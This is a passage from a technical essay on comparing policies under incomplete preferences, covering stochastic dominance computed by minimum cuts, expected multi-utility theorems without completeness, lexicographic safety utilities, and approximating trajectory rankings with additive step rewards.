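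We don't need to list every upward-closed set. Give each outcome $t$ the weight $P_{\pi'}(t)-P_\pi(t)$, which is positive if $\pi'$ is more likely than $\pi$ to produce it. Then $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ if and only if no upward-closed set has a positive total weight, so we only need to find the heaviest one. Picard (1976), in *Maximal Closure of a Graph and Applications to Combinatorial Problems*, studied this problem in general form. A *closure* of a network of arrows is a set of points that no arrow leaves. If we draw an arrow from each outcome to every better one, the closures are exactly the upward-closed sets. As *A new algorithm for computing the maximal closure of a graph* (1990) notes, any algorithm for maximum flows or minimum cuts can find the heaviest closure.

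We can picture the flow as probability moving through pipes:

- Wherever $\pi'$ is more likely than $\pi$ to produce an outcome, a source supplies the difference.
- Wherever $\pi$ is more likely, a drain absorbs the difference.
- Pipes of unlimited capacity lead from each outcome to all better ones.

The policy $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ exactly when the whole supply can reach the drains. If some of it can't, the amount left over equals the weight of the heaviest upward-closed set, by the max-flow min-cut theorem. In the first update, $b$ and $c$ each supply 0.1, and $a$ absorbs both. In the second, $c$ supplies 0.2, while $a$ and $b$ can each absorb 0.1. No pipe leads from $c$ to $b$, so 0.1 remains at $c$. The heaviest set is $\{a, c\}$, where the second update fell short by 0.1.

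This takes polynomial time in the number of outcomes. *A new–old algorithm for minimum-cut and maximum-flow in closure graphs* gives a running time of order $mn\log n$ for $n$ points and $m$ arrows. We need an arrow between two outcomes only when no other outcome is ranked between them, and Schollmeyer and colleagues note that there are at most about $n^2/4$ such arrows. For a thousand outcomes, $mn\log n$ is then at most about 2.5 billion, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

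Schollmeyer and colleagues solve the problem by linear programming. They give each outcome a variable between 0 and 1 and require a better outcome's value to be at least as large as a worse one's. The program has a solution in which every value is 0 or 1, and the outcomes with the value 1 form the heaviest upward-closed set. In a trial with random weights on the 128 outcomes above, their solver took 239 iterations.

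So the conjecture is false if the trajectories and their order are given as a list. This seems the natural reading, because Drago and colleagues measure the complexity of their test for complete rankings by the number of trajectories. As far as their published versions show, they haven't revised the conjecture, and the workshop version repeats it unchanged. In *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a master's thesis that Metelli supervised with Drago and Mussi, Bianconi cites the conjecture as a reason to move from preferences to rewards with several components.

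### When the trajectories are too many to list

A better argument for hardness is that the trajectories may be too numerous to list. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, ten stages instead of five would allow about $10^{16}$ trajectories. A user might still describe her preference with a short rule. If the input is that rule rather than the list, computing a minimum cut can take time exponential in the length of the input.

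When only the order of outcomes is known, we can prove that checking dominance is hard. Suppose an agent makes a series of yes-or-no choices, and the user considers a trajectory good if the choices satisfy a list of logical conditions and bad otherwise. All good trajectories are equally good, and all bad ones are equally bad. Let policy $\pi$ always make the same choices, which are known to be bad, and let policy $\pi'$ decide each choice by tossing a coin. Then $\pi$ weakly dominates $\pi'$ exactly when $\pi'$ has no chance of producing a good trajectory, which means that no choices satisfy the conditions. We could therefore use a fast test for dominance to decide quickly whether a list of logical conditions can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

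This user can compare every pair of trajectories, so a utility with one component represents her preference. The hardness comes from the number of trajectories, not from incomparability, so it isn't a reason to treat partial orders differently from complete rankings.

Developers can sample outcomes instead of listing them all. Outcomes that neither policy produces have zero weight, so we can leave them out as long as we keep the comparisons among the rest. However, a sample can mislead when many outcomes are incomparable. Suppose we draw 500 responses from each of two identical chatbots, and all 1,000 responses are different and mutually incomparable. The 500 responses from either chatbot then form an upward-closed set, which has probability 1 in one sample and 0 in the other. The samples therefore make the two policies look as far from dominance as possible, even though they are identical.

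Schollmeyer and colleagues propose to deal with chance differences by resampling, or by using error bounds from Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory. These bounds depend on the size of the largest collection of outcomes from which the upward-closed sets can pick out every subset. The upward-closed sets can do this exactly when no two outcomes in the collection are comparable, so this size is the width of the order, and developers need more samples when the order is wider.

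### Linking two policies

If $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$, we can turn the distribution of $\pi'$ into that of $\pi$ by moving probability only to better outcomes. This lets us run the two policies side by side, with their randomness linked, so that the outcome of $\pi$ is at least as good every time. Fill and Machida, in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Realizable Monotonicity*, credit this result to Volker Strassen and say that Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien investigated it fully. For the first update and the current chatbot, we can link the randomness so that the update produces $a$ in a third of the cases where the current chatbot produces $b$ and in a third of the cases where it produces $c$. In all other cases, the two produce the same outcome.

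With more than two policies this can fail. Fill and Machida give an example on the diamond, with four policies that each produce two summaries equally often:

| Policy | Summaries |
|---|---|
| 1 | $d$ or $b$ |
| 2 | $d$ or $a$ |
| 3 | $b$ or $c$ |
| 4 | $b$ or $a$ |

Policies 2 and 3 both dominate policy 1, and policy 4 dominates both of them, but we cannot link all four at once. If we could, policies 2 and 4 would have to produce $a$ whenever policy 1 produces $b$. Policy 3 would have to produce $b$ in those cases, which leaves $c$ for the other half. Policy 4 would have to produce something at least as good as $c$ there, which again means $a$. It would then produce $a$ every time, although it should do so only half of the time. So a developer who compares several versions of a chatbot may be able to link each pair without being able to link them all.

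### Which policies are optimal

If a chatbot can produce any response, a policy is optimal exactly when it never produces a response for which a better one is available. Moving probability from a response to a better one always gives a policy that dominates the original, and no policy dominates one whose responses can't be improved. In the aspirin example, always giving the kind answer $B$ is optimal, and so is always giving the improved accurate answer $A^+$ or any mixture of the two. The policy fitted by the Bradley-Terry model, which gave the plain accurate answer $A$ 5% of the time, isn't optimal in this sense, because $A^+$ is better than $A$.

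In longer tasks, the environment limits which distributions are possible, and an optimal policy may sometimes produce a bad outcome. If the cautious and risky policies were the only ones available, both would be optimal.

A one-way score respects every strict preference but may also rank incomparable outcomes. If one policy strictly dominates another, its outcome distribution can be obtained from the other's by moving some probability to preferred outcomes, so its expected score is higher. Any policy that maximises the expected score is therefore optimal. If policies may randomise and remember what has happened so far, every optimal policy also maximises the expected value of some one-way score. This follows from a separating-plane argument, because the outcome distributions that such policies can achieve form a convex set with finitely many corners.

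So by this standard, optimising a single score that respects the rater's preferences never leads to a bad policy, though, as with single outcomes, it usually finds only some of the acceptable ones. Looking for Pareto-optimal policies under a compatible utility with several components is less restrictive, but it can also exclude optimal policies. For example, the utilities $4, 2, 0$ exclude the cautious policy.

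### Adding information about differences

The dominance relation leaves many policies incomparable, and Drago and colleagues suggest looking for less demanding versions that consider only some of the compatible utilities. *Robust Statistical Comparison of Random Variables with Locally Varying Scale of Measurement* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2023) develops one for outcomes that are partly just ordered and partly measured on a scale where differences are meaningful. A person may be able to say that one improvement is at least as large as another, even if she can't put a number on either. We can then exclude every utility that contradicts her, which can make more policies comparable. With no information about differences, we get ordinary stochastic dominance, while complete information determines the utility up to its zero point and unit, so we can compare any two policies by their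 expected utility.

Take the second update, which failed to dominate the current chatbot. Suppose the patient says that adding the missing side effect to $c$, which turns it into $a$, is at least as large an improvement as removing the jargon from $d$, which turns it into $c$. We can write the second update's lead as

$$0.1\,\Big[\big(u(a)-u(c)\big)-\big(u(c)-u(d)\big)+\big(u(b)-u(d)\big)\Big].$$

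By her statement, the first difference is at least as large as the second, and the last difference is never negative because $b$ is better than $d$. So the second update now dominates the current chatbot. She still can't rank $b$ against $c$, since scores that fit her statement can put either higher. But her statement excludes some scores, including one based only on readability, which would give $a$ and $c$ the same value.

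*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) turns this kind of test into a linear program. It fixes the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and treats the other utilities as unknowns. Statements about order and about differences become linear inequalities. A solver then finds the smallest lead that one policy can have over the other, and the first policy dominates if this lead isn't negative. The program also has a threshold $\delta$, the smallest difference in utility that counts as a strict preference. Raising $\delta$ excludes more utilities. In the diamond, a threshold of one third is enough for the second update to dominate even without the patient's statement, because $b$ then has utility at least 1/3 and $c$ at most 2/3, so $u(a)+u(b)-2u(c)$ can't be negative. But the developers chose this threshold, and the patient may not agree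 that every improvement she notices is worth at least a third of the whole range.

Some statements about differences don't settle which policy is better. In the three-outcome example, if the rater says that the upper gap, between $t_1$ and $t_2$, is at least as large as the lower gap, between $t_2$ and $t_3$, the risky policy dominates. If she says instead that the lower gap is at least as large as the upper one, the policies remain incomparable, because the risky policy is better if the gaps are equal and the cautious one is better if the lower gap is more than one and a half times the upper.

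## Utilities for preferences over lotteries

A ranking of outcomes alone leaves many policies incomparable. A person can settle more of these comparisons by also ranking *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

Suppose a traveller can drive home by a fast route $A$, a scenic route $B$, or a slow and dull route $C$. She prefers both $A$ and $B$ to $C$ but can't rank $A$ against $B$. Route $B$ is closed half of the time, and drivers who find it closed have to take $C$. Setting out for $B$ is therefore a lottery that gives $B$ or $C$ with equal probability. She may prefer $A$ to this lottery, but her ranking of the routes doesn't imply that she does.

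### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found conditions under which a single utility represents a person's preferences over lotteries. Write $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r$ for the lottery that leads to lottery $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and to $r$ otherwise. In the version given by Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, there are four axioms:

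- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, $p \preceq q$ or $q \preceq p$.
- *Transitivity*: if $p \preceq q$ and $q \preceq r$, then $p \preceq r$.
- *Independence*: $p \preceq q$ holds exactly when $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r \preceq \alpha q+(1-\alpha)r$, for any $r$ and any $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1.
- *Continuity*: if $p \preceq q \preceq r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

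A preference satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility $u$ on outcomes such that

$$p \preceq q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \le \mathbb{E}_q[u].$$

We can change $u$ only by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, an outcome with utility 0.7 is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst.

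Independence is plausible for lotteries because only one of the outcomes will happen. It would be a poor axiom for mixtures of ingredients, since few people's preferences over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*).

### Dropping completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted completeness, and mentioned that without it one might get a utility with many dimensions, but they didn't work this out. Aumann thought that all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of people, but that only completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He looked for a single utility that respects the preference in one direction:

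$$p \prec q \implies \mathbb{E}_p[u] < \mathbb{E}_q[u],$$

with equal expected utilities when $p$ and $q$ are equally good. Like a one-way score for outcomes, such a utility is good enough for choosing, but we can't recover the preference from it.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a two-way theorem. It uses a set $U$ of utilities:

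$$p \preceq q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \le \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

A preorder over lotteries has such a representation exactly when it satisfies independence and a suitable form of continuity. The original continuity axiom is unsuitable because it requires some lotteries to be equally good, and a person with incomplete preferences may find them incomparable. The new axiom is that if $p_n \preceq q_n$ for every $n$, and the two sequences converge to $p$ and $q$, then $p \preceq q$. The theorem covers finite sets of outcomes and some infinite ones, such as sums of money between a fixed minimum and maximum.

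Suppose two utilities, speed and scenery, represent the traveller's preferences. The table gives two versions of them, which differ only in the scenery value of $B$.

| Option | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| $B$ | (1, 2) | (1, 5) |
| $C$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Even chance of $B$ or $C$ | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 2.5) |

Both versions order the three routes the same way. In the first, she prefers $A$ to the lottery because $A$ scores higher on speed and the same on scenery. But in the second, $A$ and the lottery are incomparable.

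The sizes of the numbers now affect her choices. If the scenic road is open with probability $\beta$, setting out for it has utilities $(\beta, 2\beta)$ in the first version, so she prefers $A$ as long as $\beta$ is at most 0.5. In the second version the utilities are $(\beta, 5\beta)$, so she prefers $A$ only if $\beta$ is at most 0.2. A developer could find this threshold by asking her.

### Why the theorem holds

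*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo, 2002), apparently an earlier version of the same paper under a pseudonym, gives a full proof. With finitely many outcomes, we can follow it using ordinary geometry. A lottery over $N$ outcomes is a list of $N$ probabilities, so the difference $p-q$ between two lotteries is a list of $N$ numbers that add up to zero. We call it a *preferred difference* if $q \preceq p$.

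Independence implies that only the direction of the difference matters. Suppose $p-q=\lambda(r-s)$ for some positive $\lambda$, and $s \preceq r$. Then $p+\lambda s = q+\lambda r$, and so

$$\frac{q+\lambda s}{1+\lambda} \preceq \frac{q+\lambda r}{1+\lambda} = \frac{p+\lambda s}{1+\lambda}.$$

The first and last lotteries both contain $s$ with the same probability. By independence we can remove it, which leaves $q \preceq p$.

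We can also add preferred directions. If $q \preceq p$ and $s \preceq r$, then independence gives $\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12 s \preceq \tfrac12 p+\tfrac12 s \preceq \tfrac12 p+\tfrac12 r$, so $(p-q)+(r-s)$ is a preferred direction. The preferred directions therefore form a *convex cone*, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. Continuity makes the cone closed, so it includes its boundary.

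A closed convex cone is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it and have the origin on their boundary. Each of these half-spaces consists of the differences $d$ with $\sum_i u_i d_i \ge 0$ for some list of coefficients $u_i$. If $d=p-q$, this inequality is $\mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u]$, so the coefficients define a utility $u$. The utilities from all the half-spaces form the set $U$.

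In the first version of the traveller's preferences, the two half-spaces are $2d_A+d_B \ge 0$ and $d_A+2d_B \ge 0$. The difference between $A$ and an even chance of $B$ or $C$ has $d_A=1$ and $d_B=-0.5$, so the left-hand sides are 1.5 and 0. The difference lies on the boundary of the second half-space, and any increase in the scenery value of $B$ would make the pair incomparable.

The theorem also gives a utility of Aumann's kind. If $U$ is finite, we can add its members, as we did with the components of a compatible utility. If $U$ is infinite, Manolo adds a well-chosen sequence of utilities with shrinking weights.

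### How much freedom remains

The set $U$ isn't unique. Two sets of utilities represent the same preference over lotteries exactly when they give the same result after we take all nonnegative combinations of the utilities in each set, add any constants, and include the limits. For example, giving the traveller a third utility equal to speed plus scenery doesn't change the preference they represent.

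This leaves much less freedom than we had with outcomes alone, where we could apply any increasing transformation to a component without changing the preferences represented. Cubing the scenery values in the first version gives 1, 8 and 0 for $A$, $B$ and $C$. The three routes keep their order, but the traveller now prefers $A$ to setting out for $B$ only if the road is open at most one eighth of the time. If we use only two utilities, they must be speed and scenery, though we can still choose their units and zero points.

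So preferences over lotteries give somewhat better grounds for treating components as real criteria. But if the traveller also cared about fuel, and her utility for fuel happened to be a weighted average of the other two utilities, we couldn't tell from her preferences that she cared about it.

### How many utilities lotteries need

With three outcomes, the differences form a plane, because the first two entries determine the third. A closed convex cone in a plane is the intersection of at most three half-planes, so three utilities are enough. Sometimes all three are necessary. Suppose the traveller prefers $A$ to $C$ and has no other preferences beyond those the axioms imply. Her cone is then a single ray. Two half-planes can meet in a wedge or a line, but never in a ray. She therefore needs three utilities, although the order of the three routes has dimension 2.

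With four outcomes, the differences between lotteries fill three-dimensional space, and a cone there can be round. McCarthy and colleagues give a general example of such a cone, which we can turn into preferences over lotteries on four answers. Suppose each answer has a quality and a tone, and the tone is described by two numbers, such as formality and warmth. A rater considers one lottery at least as good as another if its average quality is higher by at least the distance between their average tones.

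| Answer | Tone | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 6 |

She ranks the four answers completely, with answer 4 at the top, so a utility with one component represents that order. But she can't rank answer 2 against an even chance of answers 1 and 3. Both have an average quality of 2, but their average tones are $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. Her utilities are quality minus the tone measured along some direction, with one utility for every direction in the plane. No finite set of utilities can represent her preferences over lotteries, because finitely many half-spaces always produce a cone with flat sides, and her cone is round.

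Needing infinitely many utilities may be less of a problem than it sounds. If we used only 16 evenly spaced directions, we would wrongly rank a pair of lotteries only when the lead in quality was between about 98% and 100% of the distance in tone. Nau (2006) shows in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that if finitely many comparisons imply the whole preference, the suitably scaled utilities form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. The utilities at the corners are enough to represent the preference. A developer who asks a rater a finite number of questions about lotteries, and infers only what follows from the axioms, will therefore always be able to represent the resulting preference with finitely many utilities.

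Order dimension therefore gives only a lower bound on the number of utilities needed for lotteries. Even the dominance relation derived from outcome preferences alone can need more utilities than the order needs components. For the diamond of four summaries, the order needs two components, but the dominance relation needs four utilities, one for each upward-closed set in the earlier table.

### An objection to independence

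Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, argues that anyone who gives up completeness should reconsider independence too. Suppose a consumer prefers more apples and more oranges but has no fixed rate for trading one for the other. She can't rank what she has now against a trade that gains her four apples and loses her two oranges, or against one that gains her four oranges and loses her two apples. A coin toss between these trades gives her, on average, one more apple and one more orange. If she judges a gamble by the average amount of each fruit, she prefers the coin toss to what she has now, although she prefers neither of its outcomes to what she has now.

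This violates what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that someone who strictly prefers one lottery to another must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this principle. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence.

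Negative Dominance seems compelling for a single toss, since the consumer gets only one of the two results. It seems less compelling if she can repeat the trade, because after a hundred tosses she would have more of both fruits with a probability of about 99.9%, and she clearly prefers that. So expected values are a better guide when outcomes accumulate for the same person. When a chatbot answers a hundred different patients, a kind answer to one doesn't make up for an inaccurate answer to another in the same way.

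Stronger principles of this type have implausible consequences. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed that if $p$ is incomparable to $q$, and $r$ to $s$, then an even chance of $p$ or $r$ should be incomparable to an even chance of $q$ or $s$. The rater described earlier preferred $A^+$ to $A$ and $B^+$ to $B$ but couldn't rank $A^+$ against $B$, or $B^+$ against $A$. The principle implies that an even chance of $A^+$ or $B^+$ is incomparable to an even chance of $A$ or $B$, though the first is plainly better. Lederman shows that Negative Dominance doesn't have this consequence.

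Other work keeps independence and gives up more of the remaining axioms. Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, find that any reflexive preference over lotteries that satisfies independence still has a representation by expected utilities. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, uses a family of committees, each a set of utilities, where $p \preceq q$ holds exactly when every committee has at least one member that gives $q$ at least as high a value as $p$. For example, if there are three utilities and every pair of them is a committee, then $p \preceq q$ holds exactly when at least two of the three give $q$ at least as high a value as $p$, which is majority voting. Majority preferences can be circular, so this kind of representation can cover raters with circular preferences, which a compatible utility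 can't.

### Continuity can force completeness

Economists use two forms of continuity that sound alike. *Closedness* requires that if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, then the first sequence's limit is at least as good as the second's. The *Archimedean* axiom requires that if $p$ is strictly better than $q$, then $p$ mixed with a small enough chance of any other lottery is still strictly better than $q$.

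With complete preferences and independence, the two forms of continuity, closedness and the Archimedean axiom, are equivalent. Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, proves that if a preference satisfies independence and ranks at least one pair strictly, then any two of closedness, the Archimedean axiom and completeness imply the third. The proof in the 2010 working paper of the same title relies on a theorem that David Schmeidler published in 1971. Schmeidler's theorem applies to preferences on any connected space, not just to preferences over lotteries. It requires that the outcomes at least as good as a given one, and those at most as good, form closed sets, and that the strictly better and strictly worse ones form open sets.

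Incomplete preferences that satisfy independence must therefore violate one form of continuity. The two-way theorem keeps closedness, so an arbitrarily small risk can turn a strict preference into incomparability. In the first version, the traveller strictly prefers $A$, with utilities $(2,1)$, to an even chance of $B$ or $C$, with utilities $(0.5,1)$. If $A$ carries a 1% risk of ending up on $C$, its utilities fall to $(1.98,0.99)$, and the two options become incomparable. The same happens with any smaller risk. This seems a minor drawback, since it affects only preferences on the boundary of the cone, and a small risk never reverses them.

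The result also limits how we can choose the components. For finitely many outcomes, we could make every component rise with every strict preference by adding a small multiple of their sum to each. This doesn't work for lotteries, because finitely many utilities that all rise with every strict preference would satisfy both forms of continuity, so the preference would have to be complete. For example, if we add a tenth of the sum to each of the traveller's utilities in the first version, $A$ becomes $(2.3, 1.3)$ and $B$ becomes $(1.3, 2.3)$. She would then appear to prefer $A$ as long as the scenic road is open up to 56% of the time, instead of 50%. McCarthy and colleagues prove that a set of such utilities always exists when there are finitely many outcomes, but it must be infinite unless the preference is complete or has no strict preferences.

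Closedness can be hard to state correctly when there are infinitely many outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues study preferences on *mixture spaces*, which include lotteries and anything else that can be mixed in the same way. They show that a weak form of closedness, which only concerns mixtures of two lotteries at a time, is enough for a two-way representation if the space has countable dimension. On every space of uncountable dimension, some preference satisfies independence and this weak closedness but has no such representation. The theorem still holds on these spaces if there is also a countable list of improvements such that every other improvement is at most finitely many times as large as one on the list. Leonetti considers lotteries that each involve only finitely many outcomes, and uses a form of closedness based on sequences. The theorem then holds exactly when the whole set of outcomes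 is countable. These difficulties don't arise for tasks with finitely many trajectories.

### Utilities without continuity

Some people reject every form of continuity because they think certain risks are never worth taking. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that even without continuity, completeness, transitivity and independence are enough to represent a preference by expected utilities, provided the utilities are lists of numbers compared lexicographically, like the safety and helpfulness grades earlier.

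Shakerinava and colleagues apply this to safety. They assume that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery, and that the safe lotteries satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The utility then needs only two entries. The unsafe outcome gets $(-1,0)$, and a safe outcome $x$ gets $(0,u(x))$. The agent first compares the lotteries' probabilities of safety and considers $u$ only if they are equal.

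No set of utilities compared component by component can represent this preference. Suppose the only outcomes are an injury, a slow delivery and a fast delivery. The cone of preferred differences is then a half-plane that contains only half of its boundary line, because at equal risk the agent prefers a faster delivery to a slower one. Comparing utilities component by component would instead give an intersection of half-planes that include their boundaries, which would either contain the whole line or be smaller than the half-plane.

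For tasks with several steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness, by which past events don't affect preferences about the future unless they end the task. If $e$ is an event that doesn't end the task and $\tau$ is what follows, the utilities satisfy

$$u_1(e\tau)=u_1(\tau), \qquad u_2(e\tau)=\big(1+u_1(\tau)\big)\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau).$$

Here $r(e)$ is the reward for the event and $\gamma(e)$ is a positive discount factor. The reward is weighted by $1+u_1(\tau)$, the probability that the rest of the task is safe. Under an assumption similar to ordinary discounting, some policy that never randomises and depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. If developers instead set a fixed limit on the risk, such a policy may not exist, because the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the task starts.

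Shakerinava and colleagues also state a more general theorem, without the unsafe outcome, which incorrectly claims that some finite number of entries is always enough. Suppose the only possible event is a delay of one second, and an agent compares two lotteries over delays by finding the shortest delay whose probability differs between them and preferring the lottery that makes it more likely. These preferences satisfy all the axioms of the general theorem, including memorylessness, because an extra second at the start lengthens every delay by the same amount. But each delay takes priority over all longer ones, so no finite number of entries can represent the preferences. The general theorem needs a finite set of outcomes or some other restriction, but the result with two entries still holds.

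A practical drawback of lexicographic preferences is that the second entry may almost never matter, because two policies rarely have exactly the same probability of an accident. A robot that minimised the risk of injury in this way would accept any delay to reduce that risk by one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such objectives suit only cases in which no trade-off is acceptable, and that such cases may be uncommon.

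It is also difficult to reject continuity only for catastrophes. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson considers someone whose values vary continuously when there is no risk, and argues that if she accepts continuity in easy cases, transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs commit her to accepting small risks of catastrophe too. A similar argument applies to a series of harms that runs in small steps from a bruise to death. Suppose that for each harm, the agent would rather face some tiny chance of the next one than suffer the present one for certain. By independence and transitivity, it would then accept a much smaller chance of death to avoid a bruise. A designer who wants to rule this out has to choose a harm in the series that the agent would not avoid by accepting any chance of the next one, however small.

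## Replacing a utility by step-by-step rewards

The utilities we have considered give numbers to whole trajectories, but developers usually need additive rewards to plan efficiently.

### Why planning needs rewards for single steps

With additive rewards, a computer can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last stage, it picks the action with the highest reward in each state. At the stage before, it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state, and so on. Rewards from earlier steps don't affect these choices, because they add the same amount to every option. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 stages, the computer makes 50 choices, one for each state and stage. If the utility depends on the whole trajectory, the best last action may depend on all earlier states and actions as well as the current state, and the last stage alone can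 have $40^4\times 10$, or 25.6 million, situations.

Any utility can be written as a sum of rewards for each step if the reward for a step may depend on everything before it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory. This doesn't make planning easier, because the agent has to remember its whole history, so we need to know whether there are rewards that depend only on the state, the action and the stage.

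Suppose a robot carries two loads across a hospital and takes corridor $a$ or corridor $b$ each time. Both trips start from the same place, so there is one state, and there are four trajectories: $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$. If a manager ranks them in that order from best to worst, additive rewards can represent her ranking. For example, corridor $a$ can earn 2 points on the first trip and 1 on the second, while corridor $b$ earns 0 on both.

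But suppose she wants the robot to keep to one corridor so that people can use the other, and ranks the trajectories $aa, bb, ab, ba$. Whatever rewards we choose,

$$u(aa)+u(bb)=u(ab)+u(ba),$$

because each side contains all four steps exactly once. She prefers $aa$ to $ab$ and $bb$ to $ba$, so the left side would have to be larger. Additive rewards therefore can't represent her ranking. They can represent only 8 of the 24 possible rankings of these trajectories, namely those in which the best and the worst trajectory differ on both trips.

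In general, this kind of conflict is the only obstacle. If we can list some strict preferences, possibly with repetitions, so that the better trajectories together contain exactly the same steps as the worse ones, then no additive reward respects all these preferences. If there is no such list, suitable rewards exist, by Gordan's theorem on linear inequalities. Adding components doesn't remove the conflict, because the better trajectories would need a total at least as high in every component and higher in at least one, but the two totals are equal.

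### The quadratic programme

When exact rewards don't exist, developers can look for approximate ones. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) translated problems with preferences into problems with several rewards, but assumed that the rewards were Markovian and left the non-Markovian case open. Drago and colleagues handle that case by choosing the utility and the rewards together. A ranking puts few limits on the sizes of the utilities, so they look for the sizes that additive rewards can match best.

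For a complete ranking, number the $N$ trajectories from best to worst. Let $u$ be the list of their utilities and $r$ the list of rewards, with one entry for each combination of state, action and stage. The matrix $B$ has a row for each trajectory and a column for each step, with a 1 where the trajectory contains the step and a 0 elsewhere, so $Br$ lists the total rewards. The programme is

$$\min_{u,\,r}\ \|u-Br\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad u(i+1)\le u(i)-\varepsilon,\quad u(1)=1,\quad u(N)=0.$$

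The objective adds up the squared differences between each trajectory's utility and its total reward. The minimum gap $\varepsilon>0$ prevents the solution from giving two trajectories equal utilities when the rater prefers one to the other. The last two conditions fix the scale, since otherwise we could reduce the error by shrinking the utilities. Together these constraints require $\varepsilon$ to be at most $1/(N-1)$. (The paper's sentence introducing the gap reverses the inequality, but the programme is correct.) If the rater considers two trajectories equally good, we should give them equal utilities but keep separate rows for them, because they may contain different steps.

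For any fixed $u$, finding the best rewards is an ordinary least-squares problem. Drago and colleagues write its solution as $r=(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top u$ and substitute it into the objective, which leaves a convex programme in $u$ alone. According to a footnote in the ICML paper, repeated in the workshop version, the inverse exists if we include all trajectories. This is false for two or more stages. Every trajectory contains exactly one step from each stage, so the columns for any one stage add up to a column of ones. The columns of $B$ are therefore linearly dependent whichever trajectories we include, and $B^\top B$ has no inverse. In the example with 200 columns, at most 196 are independent.

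We replace the inverse with the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse $B^+$, which gives a least-squares solution even when the columns of $B$ are dependent. The objective becomes $\|(I-BB^+)u\|^2$. The total rewards that best fit a given $u$ are still unique, but the rewards for single steps aren't. For example, we can add a constant to every reward at one stage and subtract it from every reward at another without changing any total.

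For a partial order, Drago and colleagues start from a realizer with $m$ rankings. Each ranking supplies the constraints for one component, and the objective is the sum of all components' squared errors. Nothing links the components, so this amounts to solving $m$ separate programmes.

The paper states that the minimum error $\eta^*$ is zero if additive rewards can represent the order and positive otherwise. But the error also depends on the realizer. Suppose the manager can't rank any of the four trajectories above another. The ranking $aa, ab, ba, bb$ and its reverse form a realizer with no error. The ranking $aa, bb, ab, ba$ and its reverse also form a realizer, but the minimum error is then 0.605 for a gap of 0.1. A positive error may therefore mean only that a different realizer would have been better. Too large a gap can also cause a positive error.

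The programme can be solved in time polynomial in the number of trajectories, but the earlier five-stage example would need up to 102 million variables per component. The final rewards are easy to plan with, but finding them this way is practical only for short tasks or a sample of trajectories.

### A ranking that step rewards distort

For the manager's ranking $aa, bb, ab, ba$, the constraints set $u(aa)=1$ and $u(ba)=0$. The squared distance from $u$ to the nearest additive utility is

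$$\tfrac14\big(u(aa)+u(bb)-u(ab)-u(ba)\big)^2=\tfrac14\big(1+u(bb)-u(ab)\big)^2.$$

Since $u(bb)$ must exceed $u(ab)$ by at least $\varepsilon$, the minimum is $(1+\varepsilon)^2/4$, which is 0.3025 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. Every solution with $u(bb)=u(ab)+0.1$ reaches this minimum, and $u(ab)$ can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. The table shows two of these solutions.

| Trajectory | Utility, first solution | Total reward | Utility, second solution | Total reward |
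|---|---|---|---|---|
| $aa$ | 1 | 0.725 | 1 | 0.725 |
| $bb$ | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| $ab$ | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.7 | 0.975 |
| $ba$ | 0 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |

Both solutions put $bb$ 0.45 below $ab$, although the manager prefers $bb$. The robot still chooses $aa$ with the first solution, but with the second it chooses $ab$, which is third on the manager's list. It chooses $ab$ whenever $u(ab)$ exceeds 0.45. All these solutions have the same error, so which corridor the robot takes can depend on which solution the solver returns.

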